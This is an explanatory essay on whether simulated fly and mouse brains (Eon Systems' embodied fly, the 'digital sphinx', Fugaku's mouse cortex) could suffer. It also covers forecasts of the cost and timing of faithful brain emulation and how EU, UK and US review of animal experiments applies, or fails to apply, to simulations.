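In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that wanders over sand, stops to groom, and eats a slice of banana. Beside it, dots in the shape of a fly's brain light up. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the behaviours came from "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" (quoted in Futurism). In *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, Nemitz (2026) presented the fly as a real copy of a biological brain. A couple of days after the video appeared, chief executive Michael Andregg announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

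Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest and describes a combination of existing parts. The brain is mainly the model published by Shiu, who now works for the company, and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that researchers built from X-ray scans.

The program exchanges information between the brain model and the simulated body every 15 milliseconds. When a simulated foot touches sugar, the program activates the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model calculates a response. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts it into instructions such as a speed or a turn. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs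 move. The movement changes what the simulated fly touches and tastes, and the cycle starts again.

So the simulated brain doesn't work out how to walk. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon's simulation has none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on reaching sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video.

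Eon Systems concedes most of this. The company chose by hand how strongly the brain's activity should affect the body, and it read only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. It calls the activity in the visual system "decorative" because that activity hardly affects what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the fly approaches the banana without being hungry.

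The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to connect the brain to the body. That conflicts with the company's statement that it set the links by hand, and Eon had not published the code for them. On either account, the ability to walk did not come from the connectome. Shiu told the magazine that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* asked for agreed standards before anyone makes such claims again.

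Reports also differ on the number of neurons. Shiu and colleagues simulated 127,400, using a version of the FlyWire map that contains 127,978 according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. A later version contains 139,255, which fits Eon's figure of about 140,000. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives over 125,000, a round figure that also appears in the original paper. Most of the neurons missing from the earlier version were light-detecting cells in the eyes. Their absence matters little for suffering, especially in a fly whose vision doesn't affect its behavior.

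"We don’t know what its experience is - nobody does," Andregg says of the fly in RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026). He adds that the company takes seriously the possibility that the fly has experiences and is working to give it a rich environment. A richer environment would do little for a fly that barely uses its vision and can't form lasting memories. If this simulation can feel anything bad, the most likely cause would be a signal that a real fly avoids, such as a bitter taste. The inputs the company describes include bitterness but nothing that detects injury, so tearing off one of the simulated legs could send the brain no signal of damage.

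### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues showed that a simulated fly's ability to walk proves little about the brain model controlling it. They attached the roundworm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly's body and called the result a digital sphinx, after the mythical creature made from parts of different animals.

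The fly's body sent sensory signals to the worm's neurons, whose connections stayed fixed. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Brunton's team trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving the body as real flies do. After training, the sphinx walked convincingly.

A worm has no legs, so its connectome can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. The trained network must have supplied the coordination. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that 300 neurons produce activity varied enough for a trained network to turn into realistic leg movements. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus suspects that almost any random network attached to Eon's simulated body in this way might produce a walking fly.

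The experiment would be stronger with more controls. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked the team to shuffle the worm's connections or substitute a random network, because the claim that either would work was untested. Another reviewer noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically and that walking is also rhythmic, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. If so, the worm's brain contributed that rhythm, but not a fly's way of walking.

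The third reviewer asked how Brunton's team could have discovered that their model was poor if they hadn't known it from the start. Shuffling the wiring is one way to check. When Shiu and colleagues did this with their brain model, the response to sugar almost disappeared, which suggests that the response depended on the fly's connectome. Nobody has published such a check for the walking in Eon's video.

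Although the sphinx walks like a fly, a functionalist has no reason to credit its 302-neuron network with a fly's capacity for pain. Whatever might make harm feel bad to a fly is in the fly's nervous system, which the sphinx lacks. At most, the sphinx is a crude model of a worm, receiving signals that no worm receives.

### The male fly and its many owners

Brain-only models leave out the nerve cord, but in 2026 two teams published maps that include it. The first map, by a team led from Harvard and Princeton, appeared in *Nature* in June, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes that team's finding that the neurons driving muscles and internal organs are influenced mainly by sensory cells in the same part of the body, and that longer connections to and from the brain link these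 local loops.

The second map covers a male fly. Google produced it with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it for Google on 3 September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. That is more than FlyWire has, mainly because this map includes the nerve cord.

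The nerve cord could let a simulated fly walk with much less help from trained controllers. That alone would do little to make it a candidate for suffering, since even a headless fly can kick and groom. But signals from the abdomen's damage-sensing neurons also pass through the cord on their way to the brain. A modeller can now stimulate the counterparts of those neurons in a single map of the brain and cord and see whether the activity reaches the regions that help living flies avoid places where they were harmed.

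Anyone can download the male map, and within weeks hobbyists had connected it to Doom, Minecraft and a robot. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) mentions hundreds of such projects, including one that puts a fly on a computer's desktop and another that connects a fly to Super Mario 64. These projects take little time or money. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how, after Eon's announcement, its writer reproduced part of the company's fly in about three days.

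One of the most popular videos showed a simulated fly playing Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players slice coloured blocks in time to music. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines how such demonstrations work. The fly's creator had trained it heavily on one song. It couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. In other projects, hobbyists added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or let training change the strengths of the connectome's own connections. In most of the projects whose code Mineault could find, no complete path ran from the senses through the intact connectome to movement.

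Training of this kind differs from animal learning, though it can look similar. When a fly learns to avoid a place, its own experience changes its synapses. In this training, an optimisation program outside the simulation adjusts numbers until the score improves. A functionalist shouldn't count that as the simulated fly learning from harm, even if the programmer calls a low score a punishment.

One Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault answers that nobody has uploaded a fly, that the virtual brains are not conscious, and that no fly is being tormented. His technical evidence strongly supports the first claim. Modellers still have to borrow or guess much of what a connectome leaves out, including how long signals take to cross each synapse. The claim about consciousness needs further argument, because a program could be a bad copy of a fly and still feel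 something. But the demonstrations give no positive reason to think that any of these programs feels anything, and the evidence that flies feel pain doesn't carry over to a network that has little in common with a fly.

Matt Webb, who writes about technology, largely agrees that the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, but the craze among hobbyists still makes him uneasy, partly because the connectome came from a living animal and partly because of where the craze might lead. He wonders how people who get used to treating a fly's connectome as a toy will treat a cat's, or software that really is sentient. He doesn't want the hobbyists to stop, but he would like people to begin practising some respect, even in very small ways.

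Like Kant's objection to cruelty towards animals, Webb's worry is about the habits people form and doesn't require the fly to feel anything. It is reasonable, though nobody has shown that playing with a fly simulation makes people more callous towards animals. Making a simulated fly play Super Mario also seems far from cruel. The worry is stronger if someone tries to torment the simulation because they hope it can suffer.

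### A mouse's cortex at rest

There is less doubt that real mice can suffer. The largest detailed simulation of any part of a mouse's brain, presented in November 2025, ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the Allen Institute, which built it with several Japanese institutions, it covers the whole cortex. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 interconnected regions.

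Each neuron is far more detailed than in the fly models. The program divides its branches into many compartments and calculates the flow of ions and the voltage in each. The Allen Institute took the cells' properties from its database of cell types and the wiring from its atlas of connections between parts of the brain. No synapse-by-synapse map of a whole mouse cortex exists, so the modellers must have filled in most of the 26 billion synapses from general patterns rather than copying them from one animal.

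The Allen Institute shows the cortex in a "resting state", which in neuroscience usually means the ongoing activity of a brain with no particular task. The simulated cortex had no eyes, paws or injured nerve to send it signals, and no muscles to move.

Tamara King's work with injured rats suggests that a living animal can be in pain even at rest. But the rats' pain began with a damaged nerve, and the amygdala neurons that seem to help make pain unpleasant in mice lie outside the cortex. The Fugaku simulation includes neither the nerve nor those neurons.

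Someone who thinks that felt pain requires a cortex, as sceptics about fish pain do, might be more concerned about this simulation, because it includes the part of the brain they think matters most. Its millions of realistic neurons make it a better model of cortical tissue, but it would still have to be in the right state to feel pain, and a cortex does many things that have nothing to do with pain.

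Its intended uses could change this. The Allen Institute suggests using it to simulate Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy, and to study consciousness. To study chronic pain, researchers would have to add the kinds of signals it now lacks. The institute's Anton Arkhipov says the team is now working towards simulating the entire mouse brain, which would include the amygdala.

### Comparing the simulations

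The table compares these systems on four features that a functionalist might think suffering requires. "Internal needs" means states, such as hunger, that change with what happens to the simulated animal and affect its behavior.

| Simulation | Body | Learning from experience | Neuromodulators | Internal needs | What a functionalist should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm and later worm models | Yes | Little or none | Largely missing | Largely missing | Very unlikely to suffer, and even a faithful copy would be a doubtful case |
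| Brain-only fly (2024) | No | None | Treated as ordinary fast signals | None | Very unlikely to suffer, though it has a simple reaction to bitter tastes |
| Eon's embodied fly (2026) | Yes, with separately trained controllers | None | As in the brain-only fly | Largely missing | Very unlikely to suffer, and only a slightly better candidate than the brain alone |
| Digital sphinx (2026) | A fly's | Outside training only | None reported | None reported | No reason to expect a fly's suffering, and a poor copy of a worm |
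| Hobbyists' flies (2026) | In some | Mostly outside training | Usually missing | Usually missing | Depends on the program, but those that hardly use the connectome are weaker candidates than Eon's |
| Fugaku mouse cortex (2025) | No | None reported | None reported | None | Very unlikely to suffer at rest, because it lacks the pathways that make injury unpleasant |

Someone who thinks suffering requires living tissue or the right physical hardware could go further and rule out suffering in every row, since all of these programs run on conventional computers. A functionalist can't be quite so sure. If she thought any brief activity in an avoidance circuit was a little unpleasant, she might find a trace of suffering in the simulated fly brain's response to bitterness. But she would have to say the same of very simple devices, and most functionalists expect suffering to involve more than one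 second of altered firing.

The two fly simulations and the mouse cortex simulation come closest to being worrying, but for different reasons. The fly simulations contain a rough version of an entire brain, including the pathways by which bad tastes stop a fly from feeding, but their neurons are crude and it isn't clear that flies suffer. The mouse simulation has much more realistic neurons and is based on an animal that almost certainly does suffer, but it lacks most of the nervous system that an injury would act on. No existing program combines the strengths of both.

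A few additions would make an embodied fly simulation a more serious candidate for suffering. Its makers could connect damage sensors in the body to the brain through a simulated nerve cord, let synapses change when the fly meets something harmful, and model octopamine as a signal that alters whole circuits for minutes at a time. They could also simulate hunger, so that the fly would have to weigh food against harm. Modellers have good scientific reasons to want all of these features. Eon Systems says that extending its model to the nerve cord would be useful, and it lists hunger, neuromodulators and learning among the influences on how real flies respond.

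## How soon could a faithful simulation of a fly, a fish or a mouse be built?

Current fly simulations leave out hunger, learning and most neuromodulators, mainly because nobody has measured how these work across a whole brain. Computers are already fast enough to run a much better fly simulation, so the timing of a faithful one depends mostly on how soon neuroscientists can collect the missing data. A faithful simulation of a fly or a larval fish could plausibly exist by the early 2030s if someone pays for it. A mouse will probably take several years longer, and could take decades.

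An emulation needs recordings of a living brain, a map of its wiring and a model that combines the two. Modellers use some of the recordings to set the model's unknown values, and keep the rest to test whether it can predict brain activity.

### What exists for each animal

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once. Nobody has done this at the level of single neurons in any animal. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the roundworm.

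The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can watch more than 70,000 of them through a microscope. They usually get about one picture a second, but the fastest neurons fire around a hundred times a second. A newer method takes 200 pictures a second but covers only a quarter to a third of the neurons, and its developers have presented data from a single fish. The wiring map is also unfinished. Several teams have imaged the whole brain, but people are still correcting the software's tracing of the neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a dataset that combines activity and structure from the same fish, and lists a fully proofread zebrafish map as still to come.

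Fly researchers, by contrast, have complete maps of the brain but struggle to record its activity, because the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through it scatter and distort light. Maximilian Schons, a physician who led the work on the State of Brain Emulation Report, writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the best recordings that separate individual cells cover about 1,500 neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain. Some faster recordings cover the whole brain, but they blur neighbouring cells together. Researchers partly make up for this with genetic tools that let them switch chosen types of neuron on or off and see what changes.

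In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million neurons at once, measuring each about twice a second. That is between 1 and 2 per cent of the brain, all of it near the surface, because scattered light prevents microscopes from picking out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down. The amygdala neurons that help make pain unpleasant are deeper, so researchers can only sample them with implanted instruments. The best map of the mouse brain covers about 0.2 per cent of it.

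### Why data are the bottleneck

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page report summary, names data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A modern laptop can simulate a brain the size of an insect's. A team at Fudan University in China has simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The bigger problem was that the team had to guess how the neurons were connected from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

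A detailed model of one neuron can have 50,000 adjustable values, so a simulated fly built from such neurons would have about seven billion. With too few measurements, many different settings of these values will fit the recordings equally well. Those settings may still produce different results in conditions nobody recorded, such as after an injury.

Even simulating a worm would take far more data than anyone has collected. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project that trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' brain activity about 20 steps ahead, or less than half a minute. The results suggest that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks had no information about the worm's wiring, and a model that used it might need recordings from fewer worms.

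A connectome can greatly reduce the number of neuron pairs that researchers need to test. The fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion ordered pairs, and no laboratory could test the effect of one neuron on the other in all of them. But only about 0.01 per cent of the pairs share a synapse, which leaves about two million to test. This shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which isn't always true in the worm.

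The summary estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates three to eight years and about $100 million: $25 million to record from 50 animals, $50 million to map their brains, $1 million for a reference map with molecular labels, $10 million for a virtual body and some experiments on neuromodulators, and $15 million in reserve.

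His budget gives no figure for the further experiments needed to model how connections grow and disappear, or for those needed to model how neuromodulators interact, because he considers both costs too uncertain to guess. The $100 million is therefore better read as a minimum. A fly emulation without these two features could not fully reproduce the lasting effects of an injury or the chemistry that makes a fly more sensitive to harm.

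### From fly to mouse

Alex Wissner-Gross of Eon Systems says in M2now's *Flies In The Machine* that a mouse has 560 times as many neurons as a fly. The ratio is closer to 500 if one counts every neuron in the fly's brain. Simulating a mouse is harder than either ratio suggests, because its brain has more than 10,000 times the volume of a fly's.

Storage grows with volume. To follow the thinnest fibres, researchers need images in which each point represents a cube about 10 nanometres across. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ such cubes. A fly's brain occupies about 0.04 cubic millimetres, so at two bytes per point its images take up

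0.04 × 10¹⁵ × 2 = 8 × 10¹³ bytes, or 80 terabytes.

A mouse's brain occupies up to 500 cubic millimetres, which gives

500 × 10¹⁵ × 2 = 10¹⁸ bytes, or a million terabytes.

The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives half that figure, which corresponds to one byte per point. Compression can already shrink such images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing, so storage would be expensive but manageable.

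The work of imaging a brain also grows with its volume. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes, working in parallel, would take five years to image one mouse brain.

Proofreading is much harder to scale. People spent about 33 working years correcting the map of the female fly's brain, at 20 to 30 minutes per neuron. A complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, mostly because its fibres are so long. Suppose the software makes one mistake in every 100,000 sections. A fibre that runs for 5 millimetres crosses about 170,000 sections, each 30 nanometres thick, so on average it would contain one or two mistakes, each of which can attach half of the neuron to the wrong cell.

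Computing is the easiest part of the step to a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The largest graphics processors in their comparison hold 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would have to run on several at once and pass spikes between them quickly. Their estimate of the processing speed needed is 100 trillion operations per second in the report, but 5,000 to 10,000 trillion on the website. A large modern cluster could handle even the higher figure.

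### The falling price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million, that proofreading it would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons recalls in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that these figures made the idea seem absurd. By 2026 he thought the job would take about five years and $100 million, a change he credits to three techniques.

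The biggest saving comes from PATHFINDER, a Google program that uses AI to trace neurons. The Wellcome report assumed that a person could proofread about 800 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. Google's results imply a rate of about 67,200, 84 times as fast. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading bill by 84 reduces it to between $83 million and $250 million.

Expansion microscopy makes imaging cheaper by letting researchers use light microscopes, which usually cost less than electron microscopes. Researchers soak the brain in a gel that swells and stretches the tissue to about 20 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer than about 400 nanometres, but that distance in the stretched tissue corresponds to about 20 nanometres in the original brain. Light microscopes can also show particular molecules if researchers label them with fluorescent tags.

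The third technique could remove most of the remaining proofreading. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins. Researchers then stain the proteins one after another. If two fragments of fibre contain the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if there is a gap between them. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 262,144 combinations. That is too few to give each of a mouse's 70 million neurons a unique label, but most neighbours will differ. In a test on about a fifty-thousandth of a mouse's brain, the method made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

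Faster proofreading alone wouldn't bring the price down to $100 million. Wellcome's imaging costs and the reduced proofreading costs add up to roughly $280 million to $550 million. Schons's figure also depends on the other techniques working on a whole brain.

The published estimates look inconsistent partly because they measure different things. The table compares them, with costs per neuron calculated for a brain of 70 million neurons.

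| Source | What the figure covers | Cost | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome report (2023) | One mouse connectome with the methods of the time | $7.2–21.3 billion | $100–300 |
| Schons's guide (2025) | The first mouse connectome | $200–300 million | $3–4 |
| Schons's guide (2025) | Each later mouse connectome | $50–75 million | About $1 |
| Schons's essay (2026) | One mouse connectome in about five years | $100 million | $1.40 |
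| Summary of the emulation report | Budget threshold for a mouse connectome | $1 billion | $14 |
| Summary of the emulation report | A project to emulate a mouse | $1 billion or more | Not applicable |

The $1 billion threshold comes from a chart of falling prices. It marks how low the price per neuron must fall before a billion-dollar project could map the whole mouse brain, and isn't a forecast of what a mouse connectome will cost. The same chart projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, well below the threshold. The summary also lists a first mouse connectome among projects that cost $100 million or more, a range that includes both of Schons's figures.

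His estimates of $100 million and $200–300 million may differ because of how he counts equipment. The guide's budget includes $150 million to $250 million for infrastructure, which a project could use for several brains. The lower estimate is more plausible as an average over several mice than as the cost of the first. For comparison, the programme that produced the existing map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex cost about $100 million, though it also recorded the neurons' activity.

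### What a connectome leaves out

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years but still haven't emulated a worm. The summary's cost estimate for a mouse emulation is much higher than Schons's estimate for a connectome because a modeller also needs to know what the connections do.

The strength of a synapse may be partly visible in the images. Schons cites an experiment in which researchers measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined them under an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were stronger. If that holds across the brain, software could estimate the strength of many synapses from their size.

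Neuromodulators are harder to measure. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides (small protein-like molecules) in the mouse brain, and about half are of the kind that neurons use as signals. Researchers have molecular sensors for only a few of these, including enkephalins and dynorphins, two families of the brain's own opioids, so they can measure some of the chemistry that dulls pain. But nobody can yet follow such signals reliably across a brain for long periods. Labels in expanded tissue could show where the opioid receptors are, but not when an opioid reaches them.

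Images of brain tissue already include glial cells, but Schons writes that no one has yet labelled their molecules across a whole connectome and that their effect on the brain's computations is poorly understood. This gap could be serious for simulating pain, because injured flies became hypersensitive only if certain genes in their glial cells were working.

To simulate plasticity, a modeller also needs the rules by which experience changes the connections. The modeller has to work these out from living animals, because a map of the connections doesn't include them.

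Researchers could in principle measure much of this directly in a fly or a fish, but they can't yet do so in a whole mouse. Schons says that on current trends, recording a mouse's whole brain may be 20 to 50 years away, though elsewhere in the guide he says it may not happen until late this century, if at all. He hopes to work around this limit by training software to predict what neurons do from how they look, much as speech recognition programs learn from recordings paired with transcripts.

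He suggests recording activity in two blocks of each mouse's brain, each a cubic millimetre, for about ten hours, then mapping the same tissue. One block would come from the same region in every mouse, so that the software could learn how individuals differ. The other would come from a different place in each mouse, until the blocks covered the whole brain. Researchers could first test the idea in a small animal by withholding some of its recordings and checking whether the software could predict them from the map.

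Schons calls the approach speculative and says it might fail entirely. His forecast for the mouse depends heavily on it, because without it modellers would have a complete wiring diagram but know very little about how most of the neurons behave.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Sandberg and Bostrom were cautious about dates in their 2008 roadmap, but concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrical models of neurons are detailed enough, and that emulations of simple mammals could come one or two decades earlier. That implies a mouse emulation around 2030 to 2040, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. Recording methods now capture about a hundred times as much data per second as they did in 2008, and complete fly connectomes exist. But the main difficulty is still working out what an unfamiliar neuron does, the step that Koene thought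 the roadmap had skipped.

Henry Markram made a much bolder prediction in 2009, when he said that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with related aims and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

By 2024 the Blue Brain team had published a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons, or about 2 per cent of those in a rat's brain. The team had no connectome to copy, so they placed computer-generated neurons according to measured densities and connected them where their branches passed close together. They then removed connections until the density of synapses matched real tissue. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result is realistic only in a statistical sense. Schons thinks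 that the project produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

Markram's team could build a large, detailed model but lacked the data to make it a copy of any particular brain. Current forecasters at least know that this lack of data is the problem, and they are more careful to say what their dates depend on.

### Current forecasts and company plans

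Schons wrote in October 2025 that a well-validated model of an insect-sized brain could be ready in three to eight years, between late 2028 and late 2033, with an investment of at least $100 million. His optimistic date for the mouse is the mid-2030s, assuming generous funding and no major setbacks. His conservative estimate is 10 to 20 years later, between the mid-2040s and the mid-2050s.

Schons and his co-authors have an interest in making emulation look achievable. Schons is trying to attract money and people to the field, and his company coordinated the report. Philip Shiu owns shares in Eon Systems, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose, and Anton Arkhipov leads work on mouse brain models at the Allen Institute. The group is open about what is missing, and people outside the field would struggle to produce such estimates. But nobody independent has checked the dates, so it would be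 sensible to treat the optimistic ones as close to the earliest possible.

In March 2026 The Decoder reported that Eon intended to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Wissner-Gross told M2now that the company was still collecting the connectome and recordings it needed. Even Schons's optimistic estimate for the connectome alone is about five years. By 2028 Eon could perhaps run a program with 70 million simple neurons, since researchers have already simulated a mouse's cortex with almost ten million detailed ones. But Eon would have to guess most of the wiring, so the program would be a simulation of a mouse and not an emulation. Eon also has a commercial reason to promise early results.

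AI could bring some of these dates forward. In 2022, tracing the neurons in a mouse brain would have taken 1,000 graphics processors 226 years. Schons says that better software and hardware have reduced this to one or two years. AI methods also help modellers adjust millions of values at once, and may eventually predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. But they can't replace the experiments they learn from, in which people have to breed animals, operate on them and record them for hours at a time. AI progress is therefore a better reason to expect a cheap mouse connectome soon than an emulated mouse.

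Most of the work of building an emulation goes into the first copy. The fly's connectome took years to map, but hobbyists were running the male fly's map in video games within weeks of its release. If a team published a faithful fly emulation, thousands of people could soon run it on their own computers. A mouse emulation would need more expensive hardware, but many universities and companies could afford it.

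## How are animal experiments reviewed, and do the rules cover simulations?

In the European Union, the United Kingdom and at most American universities, scientists need approval before they do anything painful to a laboratory mouse, and someone has to check on the mouse afterwards. None of these systems requires approval for an experiment on a simulation, so a university could experiment on an emulated mouse without the months of paperwork that the same experiment would require for a live one.

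### The 3Rs and what they leave out

Much of the thinking behind modern review comes from *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, a 1959 book by the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch. They proposed the principles now called the 3Rs. Replacement means using a method that doesn't involve sentient animals, such as cells in a dish. Reduction means using no more animals than a reliable result requires, and refinement means changing the experiment so each animal suffers less.

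An experiment can satisfy the 3Rs and still not be worth doing. Suppose a team wants to know whether mice with sore paws prefer jazz to Mozart. The team can only find out by using mice, uses as few as it can, and keeps the injury as mild as possible. A reviewer applying only the 3Rs would have no grounds for refusing permission, because the 3Rs include no test of whether the answer matters.

The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia proposed six principles to deal with this and other gaps. Half of them concern the benefit to society and half concern the animals:

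1. No alternative method: the researchers have no other reasonable way to learn the same thing.
2. Expected net benefit: the likely benefits to people outweigh the costs and risks to people.
3. Sufficient value to justify harm: the benefits are also large enough to justify what happens to the animals.
4. No unnecessary harm: the animals suffer no more than the experiment requires.
5. Basic needs: the animals have food, shelter, rest, company and so on, unless the experiment makes this impossible and is important enough to justify the lapse.
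6. Upper limits to harm: some suffering is too severe and too prolonged to inflict, with at most very rare exceptions.

In *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu calls Beauchamp and DeGrazia's six principles arguably the most constructive step in the field for 50 years. He also points out that even the simplest of them involve value judgements. For example, if an alternative to using mice is slow or expensive, someone has to decide how much delay or expense is reasonable to spare the mice. Beauchamp and DeGrazia leave open whether animals have a basic need to avoid an early death, which matters in practice because laboratories usually kill mice when an experiment ends.

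### One mouse pain experiment, from application to inspection

Suppose a university team in the European Union wants to test whether a new drug relieves pain from nerve damage. The team plans to injure a hind-leg nerve in some mice, give them the drug in one chamber and an inactive injection in another, and see which chamber they come to prefer. Tamara King's group ran a similar experiment with rats.

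The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) sets the rules, which each member country puts into its own law. They apply to any scientific use of a protected animal that may cause at least as much pain or distress as the skilled insertion of a needle. Injuring a nerve is well above that threshold, so the team needs project authorisation before it starts.

The application has to show that the project has a permitted purpose, such as basic research or treating disease, and that the team can't achieve it without live animals. Neurons in a dish could show whether the drug blocks a particular receptor, but not whether a mouse in pain values the relief. It might be reasonable to require the team to do the dish experiment first, because a drug that fails there may not be worth testing on mice.

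The team then has to justify the number of mice. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

n = 16 / d²

where n is the number of animals in each group and d is the expected difference between the groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual animals vary). This gives the team about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If d is 0.8, the team needs 25 mice in each group. If gentler handling makes the mice behave more consistently and raises d to 1, then 16 are enough. Using too few mice would also be a mistake, because an inconclusive experiment harms them for nothing.

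Refinement is difficult in pain research. The surgery must take place under anaesthetic, and the team would normally give painkillers afterwards. But the directive allows researchers to withhold painkillers that would defeat the purpose of the experiment, which here is to study pain. The team can still provide soft bedding and stop the tests as soon as it has its answer.

Reviewers then judge the experiment's severity by the worst that any one mouse is likely to experience. An annex to the EU directive lists four categories: mild, moderate, severe, and "non-recovery", for animals that never wake from the anaesthetic. A pinprick that the mouse can avoid would be mild. A damaged nerve is harder to classify because its effects can last for weeks. Lasting mild pain makes an experiment moderate, and lasting moderate pain makes it severe. The right category therefore depends on how much the injury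 hurts the mouse, which nobody can measure directly.

The authorities would have to refuse permission for an experiment likely to cause severe, long-lasting pain that nothing could relieve, unless their government invoked a special exemption. This resembles Beauchamp and DeGrazia's upper limit.

Below that limit, the reviewers carry out a harm-benefit analysis to decide whether the expected results justify the suffering. There is no agreed way to weigh a mouse's pain against a patient's relief. The reviewers need expertise in the relevant science, experimental design, veterinary practice and animal care, and they normally have 40 working days to reach a decision. An authorisation lasts up to five years.

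The application also has to set humane endpoints, the signs that require staff to relieve a mouse's suffering or kill it even if the experiment isn't finished. The team might choose the loss of a fifth of the mouse's body weight or persistent chewing of the injured foot. The directive tells researchers to avoid using death as the endpoint when an earlier sign could be used instead.

Once the experiment starts, staff check the conditions in the cages every day. The laboratory must have an animal-welfare body that advises the researchers, someone on site who is responsible for the animals' care, and a designated veterinarian or similar expert. The people in charge of the project must stop any unnecessary pain. Each year, government inspectors visit at least a third of the establishments that use animals, sometimes without warning.

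When the experiment ends, a veterinarian or another competent person decides whether each mouse should live. Staff must kill any mouse that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain, so they would probably kill the mice with damaged nerves. If the project was severe, the authorities later assess whether it achieved its aims and how much harm it did. They also publish an anonymous, non-technical summary of every authorised project, unless the project qualifies for a simplified procedure.

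Britain has a similar process, in which the Home Office issues separate licences for the person, the project and the place. The University of Nottingham's *Animal Research at Nottingham* calls this a triple licensing system. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012), applying the 3Rs means the minister has to be satisfied that the scientists couldn't reach their goal without animals, with fewer animals, or with less suffering.

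In the United States, a committee at the scientists' own institution decides whether to approve an animal experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, pays for experiments on live vertebrates only if the committee has approved them within the previous three years. According to NIH's *4.1.1 Animal Welfare Requirements*, the committee also evaluates the institution's whole animal programme twice a year and must promptly report serious violations.

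### Do the committees reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence on how much suffering review prevents. One of the best-known studies, published in 2001 by the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog, tested the narrower question of whether committees agree with each other. Fifty randomly selected American committees supplied 150 applications they had recently reviewed, and a second committee reviewed each application without knowing the first committee's decision. The two committees agreed no more often than expected by chance, even on painful or fatal experiments.

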